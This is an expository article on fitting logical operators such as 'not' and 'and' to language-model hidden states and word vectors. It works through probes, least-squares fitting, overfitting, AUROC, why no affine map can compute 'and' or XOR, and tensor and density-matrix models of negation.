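# Do operations learned on a model's internal representations generalize the way logical operators do?

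## Background: hidden states, probes and fitted operators

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To do this, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, and researchers have looked in these lists for counterparts of logical operations. In a typical experiment, they take the numbers a model computes for "Paris is in France" and fit a formula that turns them into the numbers for "Paris is not in France". The formula often works well on statements that were not used to fit it. This could mean that the model has something like a general "not" that applies to any statement. Or the formula may have captured a regularity that holds for little beyond the kind of statement the researchers collected.

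### Hidden states and linear maps

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer below and passes on new ones. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that each of several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the text, and that the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. This is usually called a hidden state, meaning the list of numbers that the network holds for a token or sentence at a given layer. Only the state at the last token can draw on the whole statement, so researchers who want one list for the statement tend to use that state. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this for the three models they studied in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

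In GPT-J, an older open model that many of these experiments use, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is why the literature calls hidden states vectors. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to the total it received. The state after any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

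A linear map computes each number in its output as a weighted sum of the numbers in its input. The weights form a table called a matrix, and Nf is the result of applying the matrix N to the vector f. Linear maps preserve addition and scaling, so N(f + g) = Nf + Ng, and doubling f doubles Nf. An affine map applies a linear map and then adds a fixed vector.

A network's layers are not linear, so a linear map may not be able to reproduce the combined effect of several layers. Researchers use linear maps because they are easy to fit and inspect, and because many properties seem to vary along straight lines in the space of hidden states. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats that idea as a useful approximation in some settings and lists a fair number of counterexamples.

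### What "not", "and" and "or" do

In elementary logic every statement is either true or false, and the operators act on those truth values alone.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* calls an operator truth-functional when the truth value of the result depends entirely on the truth values of the parts. "Necessarily" is not truth-functional. "2 + 2 = 4" and "someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia" are both true, but putting "necessarily" in front leaves the first true and makes the second false. "Not" is truth-functional because it reverses the truth value of any statement, whether the statement is about cities or prime numbers.

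The more general principle behind this is compositionality, the idea that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). Its defenders point out that people understand sentences they have never met, and that someone who understands a few combinations of words can usually understand others made from the same words. The principle can extend beyond language, to road signs for example, if we can say what the parts are and how they fit together. The words in a written sentence are visible, but any parts of a hidden state of 4,096 numbers have to be found, and fitting an operator from examples is one way to look for them.

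Truth is also easy to confuse with polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. For example, "Paris is not in Germany" is negated but true. A map that adds the features associated with the word "not" to a hidden state changes its polarity, and on a narrow set of examples this map can look just like one that reverses truth.

### Probes, directions and fitted operators

A probe is a classifier that an analyst trains to read a property, such as truth, from hidden states without changing them. The simplest kind computes a score wᵀh, the sum of the numbers in the hidden state h weighted by the trained weights w. A truth probe outputs "true" when the score is high and "false" when it is low.

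A direction is a single vector along which a property, such as truth, varies. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They can then add this vector to a hidden state while the model runs to push the output towards "true", a technique called steering. The added vector is the same regardless of the original state.

The same vector can serve as a probe's weights or as a steering direction, and people have often reused one for the other. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best vector for detecting the concept differed from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. One reason is that a good detector avoids directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, so it tilts away from the line between the averages of the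 two classes. Steering worked best closer to that line.

A fitted operator maps one whole hidden state to another. The analyst estimates it from example pairs, such as a statement and its negation. Unlike an added direction, it can move different states by different amounts. This difference matters especially for negation. In the text half of an image-and-text model, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" and compared the differences across concepts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is good evidence that "not" adds a fairly consistent direction, but it doesn't show whether any operation takes X as its argument and returns its negation.

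### The fitting recipe

The standard way to fit a negation operator has four steps.

1. Collect pairs (f, f′), where f is the hidden state for a statement and f′ the hidden state for its negation.
2. Find the matrix N that comes closest to turning each f into its f′, in the sense of least squares: N = argmin Σ‖Nf − f′‖². The double bars stand for length, so the sum adds up the squared distances between what N produces and what it should have produced.
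3. Apply N to states that were not among the pairs.
4. Score the results.

*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) applies this method to a network trained to play a reference game. For "and" and "or", the map must take two states and return one, but the analyst can still fit it by least squares.

A toy case with two coordinates shows what the calculation does. Let the first number be topic, with 1 for geography and −1 for chemistry, and let the second be truth, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Suppose the model yields these four pairs:

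| Statement | f | f′ |
|---|---|---|
| true, geography | (1, 1) | (1, −0.6) |
| false, geography | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| true, chemistry | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| false, chemistry | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A perfect negation would keep the topic and reverse the sign of truth. Three of the pairs behave that way and one is a little off. The least-squares solution is N = F′Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of F are the starting states and the columns of F′ the targets. Here it comes out as:

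new topic = topic  
new truth = 0.1 × topic − 0.9 × truth

The fitted operator is nearly right. Its squared errors over the four pairs add up to 0.08, and it sends a new state (0.5, 0.8) to (0.5, −0.67), close to the ideal (0.5, −0.8). By these scores it looks like a good negation operator. But the one irregular pair has made the new truth value depend slightly on topic, and far from the fitting data this dependence is enough to make the operator fail. A true statement from a remote field, with topic 10 and truth 1, gets a new truth value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, which is still on the "true" side, so the operator has not negated it.

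One common way to score an operator is to measure how close Nf is to the real f′. But a statement and its negation share nearly all their words, so their states may already be close. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, the difference between "X" and "not X" was 31 percent of a vector's length. Two vectors of equal length that far apart have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so an operator could reach that score by changing nothing. Another common method, scoring with a probe, avoids this problem because the probe detects only whether the truth value has flipped, but the score is then only as trustworthy as the probe.

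A more demanding test is whether a fitted operator reproduces the model's own output. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) built affine operators for 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They applied each operator to new subjects, passed the result to the part of the model that picks the next token, and counted how often that token matched the full model's choice. For almost half of the relations, the tokens matched more than 60 percent of the time.

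### Overfitting and the choice of test set

Researchers fit an operator or a probe on a training set of examples and score it on a separate test set. They need the test set to detect overfitting, because a sufficiently flexible map can reproduce the training examples perfectly and still be useless on others.

Fitted operators are very flexible. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has more than 16 million adjustable numbers, as Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. Each example pair supplies 4,096 equations, so with fewer than 4,096 independent pairs, infinitely many matrices fit the training set exactly.

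If we keep only one training pair in the toy case, (1, 1) → (1, −1), very different maps can fit it exactly. One preserves the topic and reverses the truth value. Another copies the old truth value into the topic slot and puts the old topic, with its sign reversed, into the truth slot. Given a false statement about geography, (1, −1), the first map returns (1, 1), a true statement about geography, and the second returns (−1, −1), a false statement about chemistry.

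Analysts usually either constrain the fit by penalising large weights, a method called ridge regression, or estimate the operator another way. Hernandez and colleagues computed their operator from the model's derivatives at eight examples and found that it outperformed an ordinary regression fitted to the same number of examples.

A test set reveals overfitting only to the extent that it differs from the training set. If both consist of sentences about cities and countries, a map that works only on such sentences will pass. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports an example from a related problem, using probes to detect malicious requests. The probes scored between 98.8 and 100 percent on test examples from the same dataset as their training data, but between 7.5 and 34.2 percent on two other collections of malicious requests.

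### AUROC

Many of these studies report their results as AUROC (often just AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof. For example, suppose a truth probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The probe scores the true statement higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

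An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means that the probe orders every pair backwards. A probe that scores near 0 therefore separates the classes well, but with the wrong sign. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a probe that scores every statement above the cut-off for "true" can still have an AUROC of 1 if every true statement scores higher than every false one.

### Three claims a high score might support

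Researchers can draw at least three conclusions from a good probe score. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, complains that the literature has often described these conclusions with words like "quality" and "usability" without defining them precisely.

The most modest conclusion is that the hidden state contains information that distinguishes, say, true negated statements from false ones. A probe can support this if the analyst rules out that the probe learned the distinction itself. A large probe may "learn the task", as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) puts it, so researchers use control tasks with random labels to measure how much a probe can memorize.

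A stronger conclusion is that one operation works for all arguments, as logical negation does. Supporting it requires tests on arguments that differ from the training set in topic, wording, polarity or complexity, because more test sentences of the same kind add little. Christ and colleagues applied each relation operator to the subjects of every other relation, and found that several scored above 0.7 on relations they were not fitted on. Closer study showed that the operators extracted coarse properties, such as "country of", which a capital city and a national dish both have. An analyst's label for an operator can therefore be narrower than what the operator does, or claim more than it does. An operator fitted on negated sentences may likewise do something other than negate.

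The third claim is that the model itself uses the operation when it handles a negated sentence. Neither of the other two claims implies this. Laubrock found a clear example in the base version of a model called Apertus, before its developers had trained it to follow instructions. A probe separated true from false negated statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the model's own answers tended to rank the false statements above the true ones. After fine-tuning, the answers also separated them perfectly, and the probe's score did not change. The information was already present in the base model, but the model did not use it correctly when answering.

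To show that a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to intervene by changing that state while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Hernandez and colleagues ran their operators in reverse to calculate how the state for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to give his instrument as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They then made that change inside the model and checked whether it output "guitar". This is a stricter test of an operator than their matching score. An operator can produce a vector that the rest of the model decodes correctly even if the model never performs that calculation when it reads an ordinary sentence.

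## Theory: what logic requires and what a linear map can supply

The truth tables for "not" and "and" imply further laws, which an analyst can check on a fitted operator without knowing how the network works. A linear map can satisfy some of these laws exactly, but simple arithmetic shows that no linear or affine map can satisfy the others, however many examples it is fitted to.

### The laws and their tests

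| Law | Content | Test for a fitted operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double negation | not not A = A | Apply N twice and compare the result with the original |
| Indifference to the argument | "not" reverses the truth value of A, whatever A is about | Fit N on some topics and wordings, and score it on others |
| Commutativity | A and B = B and A | Swap the two input states |
| Idempotence | A and A = A | Enter the same state twice |
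| De Morgan's laws | not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B); not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B) | Compute both sides with the fitted operators and compare |
| Nesting | A compound statement can be part of a larger one, to any depth | Feed outputs back in as inputs, and score each depth separately |

Most of these are theorems of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The textbook *Kleene Algebra* (2025) sets double negation, idempotence and De Morgan's laws as exercises. Another exercise covers the rule that if "b or c" is always true and "b and c" is always false, then c must be the negation of b. An analyst who has fitted all three operators can therefore also combine each state with its supposed negation and check that "or" gives true and "and" gives false.

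The laws are about truth values, but a hidden state also encodes wording. "Paris is in France" and "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" have the same truth value but very different wording, so their states will probably differ. The analyst has to decide whether N²f should match f as a whole vector or only fall on the same side of a truth probe, which is all that logic requires. For word meanings, double negation may not even be the right ideal, and Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013) reject it in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*.

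Passing one of these tests doesn't mean much by itself. An operator that changes nothing passes the double-negation test perfectly. The toy operator from the background section nearly passes it on the statement it failed to negate. The first application took the truth coordinate from 1 to 0.1, and the second takes it to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, close to where it started.

An operation can also satisfy several laws of "and" without being "and". Averaging two truth values is commutative and idempotent. If the average also serves as "or", and 1 − x as "not", De Morgan's laws hold too. But the average of true and false is halfway between them, whereas "true and false" should be false. So an analyst has to check the truth table as well as the laws.

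### Negation: adding a vector or reflecting

The simplest candidate for a negation operator adds a fixed vector v to every state h, as steering does. Applying it twice should return h, but it gives h + 2v, which equals h only if v is zero. The operator also fails when applied once. If the truth coordinate is 1 for true and −1 for false, v has to subtract 2 to negate a true statement. The same v then moves a false statement from −1 to −3 instead of to 1.

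The same difficulty arises with knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "A is married to B". The method TransE represents a relation as a vector that is added to the first entity's vector to get the second's. But marriage is symmetric, so adding the same vector to the second must also give the first. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *RotatE* that only the zero vector can do this, and that using it pushes the two entities' vectors together. Their method multiplies coordinates instead of adding to them, and it can represent a symmetric relation by using only 1 and −1 as multipliers. "Is the negation of" is also symmetric, so the same argument applies to negation.

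A reflection reverses a state along one direction and leaves the rest alone. Let u be a vector of length 1. The number uᵀh measures how far h extends along u, and the reflection subtracts twice that amount:

Nh = h − 2(uᵀh)u, or N = I − 2uuᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Because uᵀu = 1, applying N twice restores the original:

N² = I − 4uuᵀ + 4u(uᵀu)uᵀ = I.

For example, take u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then uᵀh = 2, and the reflection gives (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2). The new state's component along u is −2, so a second reflection adds 4u and returns (2, 1). *Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026) proves the general case and notes that the reflection preserves every direction at right angles to u. If u is the truth direction and topic lies at right angles to it, negation leaves the topic unchanged.

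If the true and false states lie on either side of some value c instead of zero, the analyst can reflect about c with h − 2(uᵀh − c)u. This map is affine and also an involution.

Other linear involutions reverse several directions at once. *Exact ReLU realization of binary affine refinement iterates via reflection folding* (2026) uses the general result that, for any linear involution, one can choose coordinates so that it leaves some unchanged and flips the sign of the others. The matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales the directions that it doesn't turn, must therefore all be 1 or −1, which can be checked directly. The toy operator has eigenvalues of 1 and −0.9. It is close to an involution, but ten applications would shrink the part that it reverses to about 35 percent of its original size.

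Ordinary fitting data may not distinguish adding a fixed vector from reflecting, because the pairs usually run from affirmative statements to negated ones. Suppose one coordinate records polarity, with 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Subtracting 2 and reversing the sign both take 1 to −1, so both fit every pair. But given a negated statement, subtracting 2 returns −3, while reversing the sign returns 1. Telling them apart requires some pairs that start from a negated statement.

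### Why no affine map computes "and"

No affine function equals "and". With 1 for true and 0 for false, an affine function of two truth values x and y has the form a + bx + cy. "And" returns 0 for two false inputs, so a must be 0. It also returns 0 when only one input is true, so b and c must be 0 too. The function then returns 0 for two true inputs, where "and" returns 1.

The best it can do, in the least-squares sense, is −1/4 + x/2 + y/2:

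| x | y | x and y | Best affine fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Every output is off by 1/4. But if the analyst counts anything above 1/2 as true, the operator gets all four answers right. It is also commutative, and together with the best affine "or", which is 1/4 + x/2 + y/2, it satisfies De Morgan's laws.

The errors matter when the output of one operation becomes the input to the next. Suppose we build a conjunction by adding true statements one at a time. The first two give 3/4, which is 0.25 above the threshold. Combining that result with a third gives −1/4 + 0.75/2 + 1/2 = 0.625, a margin of 0.125, and a fourth cuts the margin to 0.0625. The answers are still correct, but the margin halves at each step, which makes them more vulnerable to noise. If the final reading has normally distributed noise with a standard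 deviation of 0.1, a conjunction of two true statements comes out false 0.6 percent of the time. This rises to 11 percent for three statements and 27 percent for four.

Grouping the statements differently makes the operator fail even without noise. "(A and B) and (C and D)" combines 3/4 with 3/4 and gives 1/2, which is exactly the threshold. Joining two such groups of four true statements gives 1/4, which is clearly false. Testing for idempotence would have revealed this problem at the start, because the operator returns x − 1/4 when given x twice.

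Exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, is harder still, because an affine map fails even with a threshold. For any affine function f,

f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(0, 0) + f(1, 1).

Any affine map f satisfies f(0,1) + f(1,0) = f(0,0) + f(1,1). XOR needs both values on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be at or below it, which would make the left sum larger, so an affine map followed by a threshold can't compute XOR. The best affine fit to XOR outputs 1/2 for every input.

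A statement is true if its core claim is true or if it is negated, but not both. For example, "Paris is not in Germany" is true because the core claim is false and the statement is negated. Truth value is therefore the XOR of two simpler facts. If a hidden state held only those two facts, each on its own direction, no linear probe could read truth from it for both affirmative and negated statements. A linear probe can do this only if the model has already computed their XOR.

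It may well have done so, since the layers of a network are not linear. A single non-linear step is enough to compute "and" exactly. The function max(0, x + y − 1) equals 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four cases, so its outputs can be reused as inputs without error. Hermann and colleagues mention that Socher and colleagues taught a network propositional logic in 2012 using only vectors, matrices and a non-linear step. The impossibility results above therefore restrict the operators that analysts fit, not what the model can compute.

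### Exact operators on truth vectors

One can also get exact operators without a non-linear step by changing how the truth values are written. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, use two coordinates, one for true and one for false. With (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false, negation is the swap matrix

N = [0 1; 1 0],

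where the semicolon separates the rows. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and back, so N² = I. This is also a reflection. It preserves the sum of the two coordinates and reverses their difference.

Coecke and colleagues use the example "John does not like Mary". Each man and each woman has a separate coordinate, and the verb "like" is an array with a truth vector for each man-woman pair. The vectors for John and Mary pick out one entry, which the swap matrix reverses. The matrix gets no information about who John and Mary are, so by design it acts the same way on any argument. But they chose the matrix by hand rather than estimating it from text.

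"And" needs a map that takes two vectors. A bilinear map is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so doubling either one doubles the output. It can multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which an affine map can't do. If the truth values are 0 and 1, multiplication gives the truth table for "and".

Grefenstette (2013), in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*, builds bilinear maps for the usual connectives out of rank-3 tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its rank here is the number of indices needed to find an entry, so a vector has rank 1 and a matrix has rank 2. With two truth coordinates, each tensor has eight numbers, which form two 2×2 matrices. The first input selects one of these matrices, which then acts on the second input, a vector.

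| Connective | Matrix if A is true | Matrix if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | [1 0; 0 1], returns B | [0 0; 1 1], always false |
| A or B | [1 1; 0 0], always true | [1 0; 0 1], returns B |
| if A then B | [1 0; 0 1], returns B | [1 1; 0 0], always true |

The same method works for any two-input connective. XOR, for instance, uses the swap matrix if A is true and the identity matrix if A is false.

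The tensors also accept uncertain truth values. Suppose A is true with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.7, so the inputs are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). The first input mixes the two matrices for "and" in proportion:

0.9 × [1 0; 0 1] + 0.1 × [0 0; 1 1] = [0.9 0; 0.1 1]

Applying this matrix to (0.7, 0.3) gives (0.63, 0.37), since 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.37. The result is another truth vector whose coordinates add up to 1, as Grefenstette shows they always will, so it can be the input to the next connective. When the truth values are definite, no error builds up, and the operators work at any depth.

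### Between true and false

In the example, 0.63 is the correct probability only if A and B are independent. Entering A twice gives 0.81 for "A and A", which should be 0.9, and "A and not A" gets 0.09 when it should be 0. These errors occur because the tensor cannot detect that both inputs concern the same statement.

No other formula removes the problem entirely. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026) presents a program that searches for violations of logical laws in 14 systems of truth values, most of which allow any value from 0 to 1. The systems on that interval all agree with ordinary logic at exactly 0 and 1 but differ in between. There, multiplication still satisfies commutativity, double negation and De Morgan's laws, but not idempotence. Only the ordinary system with two truth values satisfied every law tested.

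Three of these systems give the following results for a statement with a truth value of 0.6, using 1 − x for "not":

| Formula for "and" | A and A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of x and y | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| x × y | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary laws | 0.6 | 0 |

Each formula breaks at least one of the two laws, but all three would give the right answer on every clear case. A probe's score for a hidden state is rarely exactly 0 or 1, so a fitted "and" will usually have to handle intermediate scores. Tests on obviously true and obviously false statements can't show which of these formulas, if any, it resembles on those scores.

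### Where linear maps fall short

Grefenstette's doctoral thesis, *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013), examines how far the approach extends. If a single number represents a truth value, with 0 for false, negation can't be linear, because every linear map sends 0 to 0 and negation has to send false to true. With two numbers, all the ordinary connectives are multilinear, meaning linear in each input separately.

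The one-number result depends on representing "false" as 0. If false is −1 and true is 1, multiplying by −1 is a linear negation. With 0 and 1, the affine map 1 − x works. So the obstacle to negation is mostly the choice of origin, which an analyst can fix by allowing an offset. An offset isn't enough for "and", because "and" requires multiplying the inputs.

"All" and "some" are harder to represent with multilinear maps. Grefenstette represents a set as a vector with a 1 for each member and a 0 for each nonmember. "All Greeks are human" is then true if taking the smaller value at each coordinate of the vectors for Greeks and humans gives the vector for Greeks. The map that performs this test isn't multilinear. The vector for an empty set is all zeros, so doubling it leaves the output unchanged, whereas a multilinear map would have to double the output. The same argument shows that the map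 for "some" isn't multilinear either. Grefenstette concedes that these definitions may be naive, and doesn't prove that every possible encoding of "all" and "some" would fail.

Bilinear maps are also hard to scale to whole hidden states. A bilinear map on truth vectors has eight parameters, but one on states of 4,096 numbers would have 4,096³, or about 69 billion, far more than an analyst could estimate from a typical set of examples. An additive map, which transforms each state with a matrix and sums the results, needs at most two matrices, or about 34 million parameters. Andreas and Klein fitted an additive map for conjunction, but on truth values such a map has the same limits as the affine "and".

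An analyst could avoid most of this problem by reading a truth value from each state, combining the two values with one of the small tensors, and writing the result back along the truth direction. That would work only if the same direction gave the truth value of every statement, whatever its topic, polarity or complexity. The algebra can't establish this, and the thesis leaves open how to define or learn connectives for vectors that represent more than truth. Grefenstette does suggest that defining words like "and" and "not" by hand is more reasonable than learning them from text, since there are few of them and logic already specifies what they do.

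## Word-vector semantics: "not" and "and" built by hand and learned from data

Researchers tried to build "not" and "and" operations for vectors well before large language models existed. The vectors stood for words and short phrases, so they encoded topic, tone and habits of usage as well as anything that bears on truth. Some researchers wrote the operations by hand, and others estimated them from examples with much the same method that analysts now apply to hidden states. Both groups had to decide what vector "not cold" should have, a question that truth tables don't raise.

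### Vectors for words, matrices for "not"

Distributional semantics represents a word as a vector based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. In the simplest version, each coordinate of the vector is the number of times the word occurs near one other word. Programs such as word2vec instead learn vectors of a few hundred numbers by predicting words from their neighbours. Either way, "dog" and "wolf" get similar vectors because they occur near many of the same words.

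This method works badly for negation. *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues, 2017) compares "A dog was barking" with "No dog was barking". The words around "dog" are almost the same in both, so a vector for "no dog" computed from its contexts is very close to the vector for "dog". The vectors of opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are close for the same reason.

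In 2010 two groups proposed treating some words as operations on the vectors of other words. Baroni and Zamparelli represented nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, so the matrix for "red" turns the vector for "car" into one for "red car". They estimated each matrix from the vectors of nouns and phrases observed in text. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark based the shape of each operation on grammar. An intransitive verb takes one noun, so it is a matrix, and a transitive verb takes two, so it is an array with three indices.

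"Not" can be a matrix whether it is built by hand or learned from data. For sentences, Coecke's group used the swap matrix from the theory section. Kruszewski and colleagues doubt that swapping coordinates would mean anything for vectors of contexts, because no pair of coordinates in those vectors stands for true and false.

### Removing a meaning by projection

One of the first explicit negations for word vectors came from document search. Someone interested in spiders might search for "web NOT internet". Most search systems handled this by retrieving documents about "web" and then deleting those that contained the string "internet". Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, removed the unwanted meaning from the query itself. If a is the vector for "web" and b is the vector for "internet", scaled to length 1, then

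a NOT b = a − (bᵀa)b.

The formula removes the part of a that lies along b. The result is at right angles to b, so its cosine similarity with "internet" is 0.

Projection subtracts half as much as the reflection in the theory section. For the example used there, with b = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), it gives (0.8, −0.6), and projecting again gives the same vector. Projection is therefore idempotent (applying it twice is the same as applying it once) and not an involution. This suits a search engine, where repeating "NOT internet" shouldn't bring back results about the internet. No other operation can undo the projection either, since (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) both end up at (0.8, −0.6).

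The formula also needs two arguments, because it computes "A and not B". It gives no single vector for "not B" alone, since every vector at right angles to b would qualify. In a 300-dimensional space, those vectors form a 299-dimensional subspace. If "not B" means this whole subspace, double negation does hold, because the only vectors at right angles to all of it are the multiples of b. But then a word is a vector while its negation is a subspace, so an operation defined on word vectors can't be applied to the negation.

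To exclude several unwanted meanings from a query, the search engine uses one of De Morgan's laws, by which "not b and not c" equals "not (b or c)". Here "b or c" is the plane that contains both vectors, and the search engine removes the part of the query vector that lies in that plane. Removing b and then c separately can fail, because subtracting a multiple of c puts some of b back unless the two are at right angles.

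Kruszewski and colleagues object that the result shares too little with b to serve as a general "not". An Italian who isn't Roman still has a lot in common with Romans, such as speaking Italian. If "Italian" and "Roman" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vector for "Italian NOT Roman" has a similarity of 0 with "Roman" and only 0.6 with "Italian", because the projection removes everything the two words share.

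### Reversing part of a vector

Hermann and colleagues started from the observation that something that is not red still has a colour. They divided the representation of a word into three parts. The domain says what kind of property the word is about, the value says which property it is, and the function, a separate matrix, determines how the word affects others. "Red" and "blue" share a domain and differ in value. Negation should keep the domain and the function and reverse the value, while also making it smaller, because "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". The matrix that does this to the vector is

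J_μ = diag(1, …, 1, −μ, …, −μ), with 0 < μ < 1,

which has 1s on the diagonal for the domain coordinates, −μ for the value coordinates, and 0 everywhere else.

For example, let μ be 0.5 and let "good" be (1, 1), where the first component is the domain and the second is the value. "Not good" is then (1, −0.5), and "not not good" is (1, 0.25), which is mildly positive. The eigenvalues of J_μ are 1 and −μ, so it isn't an involution. J_μ is meant to shrink the component it reverses, whereas the same shrinking was an error in the background section's toy operator.

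They then asked whether an existing network could represent this kind of negation. In the recursive matrix-vector network that Socher and colleagues introduced in 2012, every word has both a vector v and a matrix M. The network follows the grammatical tree of a sentence, merging two items at a time. Hermann and colleagues removed its non-linear step and replaced its learned weights with plain addition. A phrase made of a and b then has

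v = M_a v_b + M_b v_a and M = M_a + M_b.

The proof that this simplified model cannot negate takes four steps.

1. For every word a, the vector for "not a" must be J_μ v_a. The model computes M_not v_a + M_a v_not.
2. These can only agree for all words if v_not = 0 and M_not = J_μ. "Not" has no content of its own and acts purely as a function.
3. The function of "not a" must be the same as that of a, so M_not + M_a = M_a, which makes M_not = 0.
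4. J_μ isn't 0, so the requirements contradict each other.

The effect of "not" extends beyond its proper scope. In "this car is not blue", the matrix for "not" remains in the phrase after modifying "blue" and then also acts on "car". The result describes something that is not blue and also not quite a car.

Hermann and colleagues claim that learned weights and a non-linear step couldn't fix the model, but their proof doesn't show this. Weights that ignored the left-hand matrix in every merger would make the function of "not a" equal to that of a, as required. But they would also make "eats fish" combine with other words exactly as "fish" does, which is a serious flaw. Hermann and colleagues' own fix gives each word a number α that controls how much of its matrix passes up the tree. Setting α to 0 for "not" removes the contradiction. They didn't test the modified model on data, and Kruszewski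 and colleagues see no way to find separate domain and value coordinates in vectors learned from text.

### "Not" and "and" on density matrices

An exact involution is possible if a matrix, rather than a vector, represents each word. In *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, Lewis (2020) turns a vector v of length 1 into the matrix vvᵀ, which projects onto v. A general word is a weighted sum of such matrices for its instances, so "mammal" combines "dog", "cat", "whale" and so on. Physicists call matrices of this kind density matrices when their diagonal entries sum to 1. Lewis instead scales them so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1, and then defines

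not X = I − X.

Each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − λ, which is the affine negation of truth values from the theory section, applied to many directions at once. Negating twice returns X. In this framework, A entails B, as "dog" entails "mammal", if B − A has no negative eigenvalues. Since (I − A) − (I − B) = B − A, negation also obeys contraposition, so "not mammal" entails "not dog" whenever "dog" entails "mammal".

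But I − X isn't linear, because it sends the zero matrix to I. The framework Lewis was extending requires operations on words to be linear, and Lewis leaves open where this operation fits.

Rodatz, Shaikh and Yeh (2021), in *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, proposed an alternative based on the matrix inverse. It replaces each positive eigenvalue λ with 1/λ, replaces each eigenvalue of 0 with 1, and mixes the two parts in equal proportion. Multiplying the eigenvalues of two such matrices, when they share the same directions, gives a simple "and". For a word with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0, the two negations behave as follows:

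| | I − X | Matrix inverse |
|---|---|---|
| not X | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| not not X | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| X and not X | 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The inverse breaks double negation badly, because the third direction, which had no part in the word, has full weight after two negations. But the inverse treats contradictions more evenly. "X and not X" has the same weight in every direction that X covers, so it carries no information beyond which directions those are, and Rodatz and colleagues interpret that as a contradiction. With I − X, the contradiction vanishes in the two clear-cut directions but leaves 0.25 in the third. Intermediate truth values caused the same problem in the theory section. *Composing Conversational Negation* (Shaikh, Yeh and colleagues, 2021), co-written by all three people who proposed the inverse, lists double negation among the properties that a logical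 negation should have, which counts against the inverse.

Lewis tested I − X on pairs of two-word sentences. "Dogs run" entails "mammals move", for example, and with both nouns negated "some non-mammals run" entails "some non-dogs move". Half of the pairs were in the right order and half were reversed, and the task was to tell them apart. Multiplying the noun's matrix by the verb's, entry by entry, gave these AUROC scores, alongside those from looking at the noun alone and from averaging the two matrices:

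| | No negation | Noun negated | Verb negated | Both negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| Noun alone | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
| Average | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.946 |

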